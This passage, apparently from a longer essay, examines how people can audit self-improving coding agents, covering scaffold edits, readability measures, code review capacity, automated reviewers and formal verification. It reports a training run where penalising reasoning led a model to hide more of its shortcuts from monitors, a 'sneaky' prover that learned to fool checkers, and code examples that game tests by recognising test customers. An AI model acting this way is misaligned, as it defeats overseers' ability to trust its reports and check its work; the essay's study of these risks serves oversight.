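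The starting scaffold also had obvious gaps. For example, it could change one line only by overwriting the whole file. The model may simply have learned in training how good coding agents handle this. But ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, from 71.7% to 83.3% with Claude Opus 5.5.

There is much less evidence about human readers. Ren and colleagues went through the patches and logs of one run by hand and found that ELITE had used the main idea of 25 of the 41 proposals available to it. So people who know the system can follow what its edits are for. The researchers didn't ask other programmers to read the code, predict what an edit would do or look for faults.

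### Readable code around an opaque model

The first premise of the argument for auditable self-improvement was that the changes are made to program text. Taken literally, this is true of all these agents, because their language models stay frozen. But the program text leaves many decisions to the model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, the code calls a model to write each patch and, if several patches score equally well, to choose one. Someone reading the code can tell when it calls a model, but not what the model will output.

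Part of the scaffold is also written in English. The sixth edit includes a request to the model for a solution that "explores a different approach". Anyone can read the request, but unlike `y % 4`, it has no fixed effect, and another model may respond to it differently.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the model matters by running the first and the best agent with other models, without changing the code:

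| Model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Nobody could have worked out from the code alone how much it would help each model. The same 308 lines added 10 percentage points to one model's score and about 40 to another's. The difference was even clearer for an agent that the system evolved with o3-mini on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. Its edits raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3%.

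Work can shift from the model to the agent's code, or from the code to the model. In one of Ren and colleagues' runs, the agent at first used the model to find a project's tests. ELITE replaced this step with ordinary code that searches for test files and builds the right command, such as `cargo test` for Rust projects. This made that part of the agent's behavior easier to predict from its code. Zhang and colleagues note that stronger models allow simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks. A simpler scaffold takes less time to read, but a reader learns less from it about what the agent does.

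### An untested case for auditing the scaffold

Even so, an auditor has reason to look at the scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that checking whether a model's weights have changed is not enough. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights.) They start from a simple limit. If the quality of an agent's work can't exceed some ceiling, then

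sum of all future gains ≤ ceiling − current quality

If quality is 0.6 and can't exceed 1, all future gains together can't exceed 0.4, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. A frozen model presumably sets such a ceiling, since no tool makes it infinitely capable, but the agent may be far below it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues hypothesize that rewriting the scaffold can let the agent find new solutions while the weights stay the same. For example, an agent might write a script for running tests in isolation and use it in later rounds to check patches that it couldn't check before. The researchers write that safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training, so a rewritten scaffold could go unexamined.

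They propose an experiment to test this but haven't run it. It would give the same model four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. For each scaffold, researchers would count the tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the count stayed the same across all four, these scaffolds would not expand what the agent can do, and the hypothesis would fail.

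Their data can't settle the question. In their tests with a fixed scaffold, a model's gains shrank from one round of revision to the next. In a separate comparison of development sessions, the amount of code changed fell from commit to commit, but it also fell for human programmers before AI tools.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results don't settle the question either. Its score rose by 30 points with a frozen model, but three of the six edits that led to the best agent make it try several times or choose among its attempts. The first agent might have solved many of the same tasks if it had been allowed several attempts too.

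If the hypothesis is right, an auditor should look at every change to the scaffold. The auditor may still need to track the model, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recommend tracking both, despite their paper's title. Reading an edit may show that the agent has a new tool, but the auditor usually has to run the agent to find out what the model does with it.

### How fast scaffolds grow

Self-editing agents may accumulate code for the same reason genetic programs do, which is that a search based only on scores doesn't reward deleting it. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *RRSI*. Their system allows fewer edits per proposal as a run goes on, rejects edits that add "inert machinery", and marks for deletion any parts of the scaffold that no longer produce gains. The resulting agents used 30% fewer tokens than agents from a search without these limits.

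However, token counts measure how much text the model processes, which can differ greatly from how much code a person has to read. A one-line loop around a model call can add thousands of tokens, while a long function that never calls the model adds none.

Neither Zhang and colleagues' study of the Darwin Gödel Machine nor Ren and colleagues' study of ELITE tests how well people understand successive versions of a scaffold. Ren and colleagues chart the size of individual patches, but not the agent's total code after each generation. The six printed edits for the Darwin Gödel Machine all made the code longer, by 51 lines on average. At that rough rate, a hundred edits would add about 5,000 lines, which is a lot to read but manageable for a small team. Six edits are far too few to tell whether the rate would hold. Growth could speed up, as it did in Langdon's evolved trees, which at first grew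 roughly in proportion to the number of generations.

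## Rewarding a system for readable code

One remedy for code that keeps growing is to include readability in the score. Parsimony pressure and library learning do this crudely by favouring short code. Newer systems have tried other measures, including ratings from a language model.

### The simplest program that does nearly as well

Suppose the shop that pays refunds has tested five rule sets on past claims:

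| Rule set | Rules | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 81.0% |
| B | 5 | 90.0% |
| C | 9 | 89.0% |
| D | 14 | 93.0% |
| E | 60 | 93.4% |

There is no reason to choose C, because B is both shorter and more accurate. The other four form a Pareto frontier, so switching from any of them to a shorter one lowers accuracy. One way to choose among them is to take the shortest rule set whose accuracy is within a set tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the shop picks D. The manager then has 14 rules to read instead of 60, and the shop makes 40 more mistakes per 10,000 claims. With a tolerance of four points, the shop picks B, which has 5 rules but makes 340 more mistakes than E per 10,000 claims.

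With a frontier, people can see this tradeoff before they choose, whereas a fixed penalty on size settles it during the search. But the frontier shows only averages. If some of E's extra rules deal with one unusual kind of claim, all 40 mistakes could affect the same few customers.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, chose programs this way. They had records of 411 people playing rock-paper-scissors against simple bots, usually for 300 rounds, and had four language models play the same bots. AlphaEvolve then evolved programs that predict a player's next move from the game so far. It scored them on their predictions and on another of Halstead's measures, Halstead effort:

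effort = volume × (different operators / 2) × (total operands / different operands)

The plain leap-year function has a volume of 45, 3 different operators (signs), and 9 operands (names and numbers) of 5 kinds, so its Halstead effort is 45 × 1.5 × 1.8 = 121.5. The formula without branches has an effort of about 20 × 1.5 × 1 = 30, so it scores better on this measure, as it does on the other counts. Wang and colleagues' prompt gave some protection against such code because it included instructions to use descriptive names and comment on any unusual calculation.

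For each kind of player, many programs predicted moves about equally well but differed in complexity. Wang and colleagues scored each program by roughly the probability it gave to the move the player actually made, then picked the simplest program within 0.005 of the best score. For the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chosen program scored 0.491, compared with 0.333 for random guessing, so choosing a program that was much easier to read gave up at most about 3% of the advantage over guessing. The best-scoring programs did at least as well as a small neural network on all five sets of players.

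The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 beat the bots more often than people did, and Wang and colleagues think the chosen programs explain why. The program for people tracks only how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the Gemini models track which move tends to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 looks back two moves. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses, because a program can predict players without working the way they do.

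Even so, the program for people is easy to misread in one place. Wang and colleagues' summary lists a bias towards repeating one's last move, and the code adds this bias to the move stored in `last_agent_choice_one_hot`. But at that point the latest move is in `current_agent_choice_one_hot`, and `last_agent_choice_one_hot` still holds the one before it, so the bias favours the second-to-last move. This doesn't affect the finding about opponents, but it shows a limit of Halstead effort, which would stay the same if one variable replaced the other, even though the program would behave differently.

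### A language model as the judge

Unlike a count of symbols, a language model can consider whether code makes sense. When Brown and colleagues searched for one-to-one mappings, they had a language model score every program's simplicity from 0 to 1. They told it to reward programs that are intuitive and reveal a shared structure, and to mark down programs that seem arbitrary or handle many separate cases. The model also checked whether the code did what its documentation described, and gave a zero for cheating, such as simply pairing off two lists.

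The final score was a weighted average of the judge's scores and a measure of how close the mapping was to one-to-one. The judge's reasons and suggestions went into the prompts for later programs.

The search solved one of three problems, finding a known mapping after 60 rounds. On the one open problem, it produced a program that scored higher than the starting one but didn't use the kind of general procedure the researchers wanted. Averaging the scores allows this, because a program can make up for a low simplicity score by performing better. With one success in three, it's hard to tell how much the simplicity score helped.

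### Refactoring the same code five times

Another option is to leave the search unchanged and have a model tidy the code afterwards. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) took 230 Java files from a teaching collection of algorithms and asked GPT-5.1 to refactor each one for readability. They repeated the request on each new version, for five rounds in all, and the model had no memory of earlier rounds.

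The share of lines that stayed the same rose from 45% in the first round to 76% in the second and 92% in the fifth. Over the five rounds, the average file grew from 58 lines of code to 73 and from about three methods (Java's functions) to about six. Comments inside the code almost disappeared.

It's encouraging that the rewriting settled down, since a system that tidied its code after every revision could otherwise keep reshuffling it forever. But the files already followed good practice, so an ideal assistant would have changed very little. After the rewriting, anyone who knew the old version of a file would have had to relearn much of it. Peitek and colleagues also report that each round occasionally broke a program.

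They suggest that the model has an internal representation of an "optimally readable" version. To test this, they also started from copies with meaningless names and from copies without comments. The code in all three sets ended up about the same length, with about the same number of methods. But the similarity score between the original files and the copies without comments, which began with identical code, fell from 0.98 to about 0.87. So the model seems to have a consistent style but not to converge on a single best version.

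A request that emphasised naming made the code less stable. In the later rounds, the model was still renaming things on about 20% of lines, sometimes going back and forth between names. An auditor who follows a program from one version to the next may find a mediocre name that stays the same more useful than a good one that keeps changing.

Refactoring made these files about a quarter longer, whereas shorter code usually scores better on Halstead effort. A system that optimised for this kind of refactoring would therefore often do worse on Halstead effort, and vice versa. Neither study tested which kind of code people understand better.

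### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

All these methods reward a substitute for understanding, and the substitute can improve when understanding doesn't. For example, a coding agent can lower its erosion score just by splitting a function. Prompts against sloppy code set no numerical target, but they don't check whether anyone understands the code either. A more direct approach is to reward a system when a reader can tell whether its work is correct.

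In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with written solutions to school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check.

They then set up a game between a large model, called the prover, and a smaller one, called the verifier. Each round has two steps:

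1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns most for a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns most for a wrong solution that convinces the verifier.

Because of the sneaky role, the verifier keeps training on mistakes it previously accepted as correct. Otherwise, the prover could succeed just by learning what an overly lenient verifier accepts.

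As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. They judged the sneaky ones less accurately, so the training also produced a model that was better at hiding mistakes from people. The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap known as the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and trains another to translate the solution into a form that is easy to check. The solver doesn't change during training, so the system keeps its accuracy. The paper reports that legibility improved qualitatively, but leaves measurements with human readers to future work. It suggests that the original tax could also have arisen because the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing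 its solution.

A translator that made programs readable would let a search select for whatever works and leave readability until the end. If the translated program is the one that runs, people can read the code in use, but someone has to check that it behaves like the original. If the original keeps running, the translation is only an explanation of it, and Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies.

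The game also requires a way to tell which solutions are correct. School mathematics problems come with answers, and tests can often show whether a program gives the right output. Hidden shortcuts usually have no such answer key. Researchers could plant some shortcuts and train a checker to find them, but the checker might then detect only the kinds the researchers had thought of.

### A penalty on written reasoning

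*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model produces this text before its answer, and people rely on it to spot problems. A LessWrong comment in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

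Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, which would have looked like a large improvement to someone monitoring only the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

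The run was small and separate from any production model. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

These figures are about reasoning text and apply only partly to code. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, but a program can take one only if the instructions for it are in the program or in something it calls. The finding applies more directly to the text around those instructions, such as comments, names and descriptions of edits. Penalizing a model for admitting to a shortcut in that text could remove the admission without changing what the code does.

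Within the instructions themselves, a penalty could change the form of a shortcut. Suppose the shop tests its refund program on invented customers who should all get their money back, and the program learns to recognise them:

```python
if claim.customer in TEST_CUSTOMERS:
    return "pay"
```

A judge that marks programs down for cheating would probably catch this. But if the invented customers all happen to have numbers ending in 007, another version would score just as well on the tests:

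```python
if claim.customer_id % 1000 == 7:
    return "pay"
```

Both versions are short and easy to follow, but only the first makes its purpose obvious. If the judge catches only the first, the search will keep the second. Google's figures don't show whether or how often this happens in code.

Google's policy is not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Code reviewers can't treat code the same way, because they have to reject a shortcut when they find one. But they could keep some of their checks out of the score that guides the search, so that the system gets less practice at passing them.

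## Reviewing and checking code that no one has fully read

Keeping some checks out of a system's score helps only if someone does those checks. In most software companies, the main check is code review, in which a colleague reads each pull request before the change takes effect. AI systems now write code faster than colleagues can read it.

### What happened when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. The engineers reached it ten months later. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

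The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Most of the extra work was approving pull requests without a comment, and the number of these approvals per reviewer roughly doubled.

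The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and bug fixes didn't become unusually common after AI-authored changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such counts miss many defects. People undo a change only after someone notices the problem it caused, so a hidden shortcut could stay in the code without affecting these figures.

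AI companies have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. This figure counts only code that reaches production and that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a day's code took a colleague an hour to review in 2024, reviewing it as carefully would now take eight hours. Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck.

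### How long the reading would take

Some of the best-known figures on review speed come from a study at Cisco. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reports that engineers got the best results when reviewing about 300 lines an hour or less, and that they became much less effective after about an hour. Based on the data, CM Crossroads sets the limits at fewer than 500 lines an hour and never more than 400 lines at a time.

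We can apply the first figure to a product described in *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). A team at OpenAI spent five months building it with a coding agent and wrote none of the code by hand. The product has over a million lines of code, according to a commentary also titled *Harness Engineering*.

1,000,000 lines / 300 lines per hour ≈ 3,300 hours

One person reading 40 hours a week would need about 83 weeks to read the finished code, nearly four times as long as the agent took to write it. If people can read this carefully for only two hours a day, keeping up with the agent would take about 15 people. These estimates count each line of the finished code once and leave out everything the agent wrote and later replaced.

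A large company can divide the reading among more people. The codebase that He and colleagues studied grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines. Reading the extra 2.5 million lines once would take about 8,300 hours, or under 17 hours each for 500 engineers. They would also have to read changes to existing code, but the total still looks manageable. However, each engineer would read only about 0.2% of the new code. In the refund shop, rule 4 was correct by itself and caused harm only through its interaction with rule 1. A fault like that is easy to miss if different people read the two rules. One person would need about ten years to read all 6.5 million lines.

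### How many faults reviewers find

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. The faults included duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, but nothing as obvious as a crash. Twenty-nine developers then reviewed the programs. When they worked without help, they found a median of 50% of the faults.

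The developers don't seem to have rushed. The programs averaged about 250 lines and the reviews about 40 minutes, which is close to the speed favoured in the Cisco study.

For some reviews, the developers started from comments by GPT-4, which had identified 42% of the planted faults on average. They again ended up with a median of 50% of the faults. They mostly looked at the lines GPT-4 had commented on and found little else. When Tufano and colleagues gave them a complete list of the faults and said an AI tool had written it, they kept nearly all of it but saved no time, because they still had to check each item.

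Newer models would list more faults than GPT-4 did, but they could steer reviewers' attention in the same way. In the apartment-price experiments, a note about an unusual apartment helped people because it drew their attention to the right thing. A review that points reviewers to the wrong lines may hinder them. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated comments only after they have written their own.

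Most defects that human reviewers find have little to do with whether the program works. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews. Three quarters had no effect on what the software visibly did, and correcting them made the code easier to understand and change. With less human review, code may therefore become harder to read before it becomes less correct. Counting the changes that people undo wouldn't reveal this decline in readability.

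*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. Its evidence includes a study at Microsoft that found reviews rarely catch deep logic errors and are mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. This finding is a good reason to let machines look for bugs, but an automated reviewer doesn't spread knowledge among people who never read the code.

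In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) takes a more moderate position. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, used to advise programmers to review every line of generated code but no longer does. He thinks every change still needs some review and a person who decides to ship it, but that having a person read every line carefully is only one way to review it. How soon a team can stop reading depends on how hard it is to check code nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss.

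A wrong colour on a web page is easy to undo, but a fault in how a self-editing agent judges its own edits can affect every later version. Osmani's argument therefore seems to support closely reading the part that judges edits, even if nobody reads the rest.

### Comprehension debt

An earlier essay by Osmani, *Comprehension Debt* (2026), uses its title to mean the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands. People notice messy code because it slows a team down, but comprehension debt can build up in code that looks clean and passes its tests, and people notice it only when they have to change something. The essay describes a student team that, by the seventh week of a course, couldn't make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody on the team could explain how the parts were supposed to work together.

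The essay also cites an experiment in which 52 software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help took about as long as the others but scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67%. Their scores differed most on debugging. The experiment tested learning rather than review, but people who can't debug code that uses a library will probably struggle to review it.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose testing whether people understand what their AI systems build. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI, much as in a thesis defence. They would need to thoroughly understand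 the design and what the code does, but wouldn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does. If they failed, they would have to stop that work, and any release that depends on it, until they had fixed the problem.

Auditors would check only a sample of projects, which is enough to detect that many of them are not understood by anyone. If nobody understands a fifth of a lab's projects, ten random audits have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one of these. But if a single bad edit is in one project out of a thousand, ten audits have only a 1% chance of even picking that project.

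### Tests and automated reviewers

A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result, so nobody has to understand how the program works. But tests only sample its behaviour. If a fault affects a share p of all inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

One version of the refund program paid every customer whose number ended in 007, which is one customer in a thousand. If the shop tests the program on random claims that it should refuse, the chance of missing the fault is 37% with 1,000 tests and 5% with 3,000. If the program made an exception for a single ten-digit customer number, even a million random tests would almost certainly miss it, but a person reading that line would probably ask why the number was there.

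Programmers usually write tests for the cases they worry about, which works better than choosing cases at random but misses problems they haven't thought of. *Comprehension Debt* gives the example of items on a screen turning transparent when a user drags them, which nobody tests for until it happens. An agent may also change what a program does and then update hundreds of tests to match, and someone has to judge whether those updates were right.

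Automated reviewers can read every change in full. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes one that the company runs on nearly all its pull requests. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The reviewer once flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication. A person still has to approve each change.

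A reviewer that raises few false alarms can still miss many bugs. Anthropic tested its reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai and missed the rest. That is still a real gain, because the company's engineers had missed all of those bugs.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested automated reviewers on bugs that people had found in GitHub projects. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs found before the code was merged and 64.2% of those found afterwards. The reviewers had more trouble with bugs that required them to connect distant parts of the code. A benchmark like this can't include bugs that nobody has found, and those may well be harder to catch.

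Sometimes the code doesn't contain the information a reviewer needs. In a small experiment, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that violated only the conventions of a particular field. One function divided an insurance premium by 365 days instead of the actual number of days in the year, as the convention required. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of these bugs, depending largely on whether they could infer the right rule from the code. A human reviewer who didn't know the convention would have the same difficulty.

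*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) reports that the best model judged about 90% of marked edits correctly, but models caught only 25% to 87% of improper edits when they had to find them on their own.

Adding more reviewers may not help much if they are all similar models. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave 55 coding tasks to 30 agents from one model family. A majority vote can correct mistakes that only a few agents make, but at least half of the agents failed on 23 of the tasks. These agents were writing code, not reviewing it, but reviewers from one family could similarly miss the same mistakes.

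### The Gödel machine

A proof can cover every input, including those that nobody thought to test. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, applies this idea to self-improvement. One part of the machine works on its task, and another searches for proofs about the machine itself. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own code, its environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how good each outcome is. The machine may replace any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving a statement of this form:

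expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of keeping the old code and searching on

The right-hand side includes any better code that the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than either waiting or never switching. If the axioms are true, every rewrite is an improvement.

In practice, nobody can write the axioms for a realistic task. For the refund shop, the axioms would have to describe how customers behave, how often couriers lose parcels, and how many people falsely report broken kettles. If the system uses a language model, the proof would also have to cover how a model with billions of weights responds to any complaint a customer might write.

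Proofs are also hard to find. If each step can go ten ways, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidate proofs of 100 steps. AI systems that are good at mathematics can search far more efficiently than by trying them all, so proofs are getting easier to find, but better search doesn't supply true axioms about customers. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so even with perfect search the machine may have to pass up some rewrites that would help. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help, so they built the Darwin Gödel Machine to test its edits instead.

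### What Rice's theorem rules out

Formal verification has the more modest aim of proving that a program has a particular property, such as never paying the same claim twice. The program may still work badly in other ways. People sometimes object that Rice's theorem makes such checks impossible.

Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in the early 1950s. It concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it. The reason is easy to see in this example:

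```python
def decide(claim):
    mystery()
    return "pay"
```

No inspection tool can determine, for every possible refund program, whether it ever pays. A program that runs `mystery()` and then pays a refund will pay only if `mystery()` finishes. Since `mystery()` could be any program, the tool would have to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

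An auditor doesn't need a tool that works on every possible program. The theorem allows proofs about particular programs and tools that sometimes return "don't know". The auditor can then reject any program that the tool can't confirm, though this means rejecting some good ones. Restrictions like the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's limit on loops also help, because they make it much easier to tell whether a program finishes.

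An auditor could also put the burden on the code's writer by requiring a self-improving system to submit a proof with every edit and refusing edits that come without one. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, because a computer only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

The main obstacle to proving code correct has been the amount of work. Klein and colleagues, in *seL4* (2009), proved that the core of an operating system meets its specification. The core has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and roughly 20 person-years. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce this work.

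### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians already use many proofs that machines have checked. Lean is a programming language in which people can state theorems and write proofs, and a small program at its core checks every step. AI systems now write such proofs too, and a proof that passes is correct even if no one understands it.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used AI to help write their paper on scaffolds and checked its algebra in Lean. The check revealed a counterexample to their conjecture that choosing the best answer from several agents could beat what the best single agent can achieve. But Lean couldn't be used to check whether their assumptions fit real agents, for example whether the quality of an agent's work has a fixed ceiling. They consider these assumptions the part that matters most.

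In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners raise a different objection. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

This objection applies only partly to audits. An auditor who wants to know that the shop never pays a claim twice can rely on a proof without understanding it, just as an engineer can rely on a theorem. But somebody has to decide which properties are worth proving. For a system that rewrites itself, that person needs some understanding of what could go wrong, which people often get from reading code.

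### The specification that people still have to read

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it should do. Suppose the specification for a sorting program says only that each item in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. This program meets it:

```python
def sort_items(items):
    return []
```

If the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no items out of order. To rule this program out, the specification must also say that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. A careful reader can notice that this requirement is missing, but a proof checker can't detect the omission, because the proof is valid.

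*Comprehension Debt* objects that a specification detailed enough to describe a program fully is roughly the program in another language. That is a serious problem for specifying everything an application does, but a specification of one property can be very short. The two conditions for sorting cover every sorting program, even one with thousands of lines that nobody can follow. They also stay the same when a system rewrites the program, so people could read the two conditions once instead of every new version. This works only if the system can't edit the specification or the checker. Lenat had to protect part of Eurisko's code from the rest of the program for a similar reason.

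The properties that people care about most can be the hardest to write down. A proof about an agent's scaffold could show that no refund above $100 goes out without a manager's approval, whatever the language model writes. But to prove that the model judges complaints fairly, someone would first have to define "fairly" precisely enough for a computer to check.
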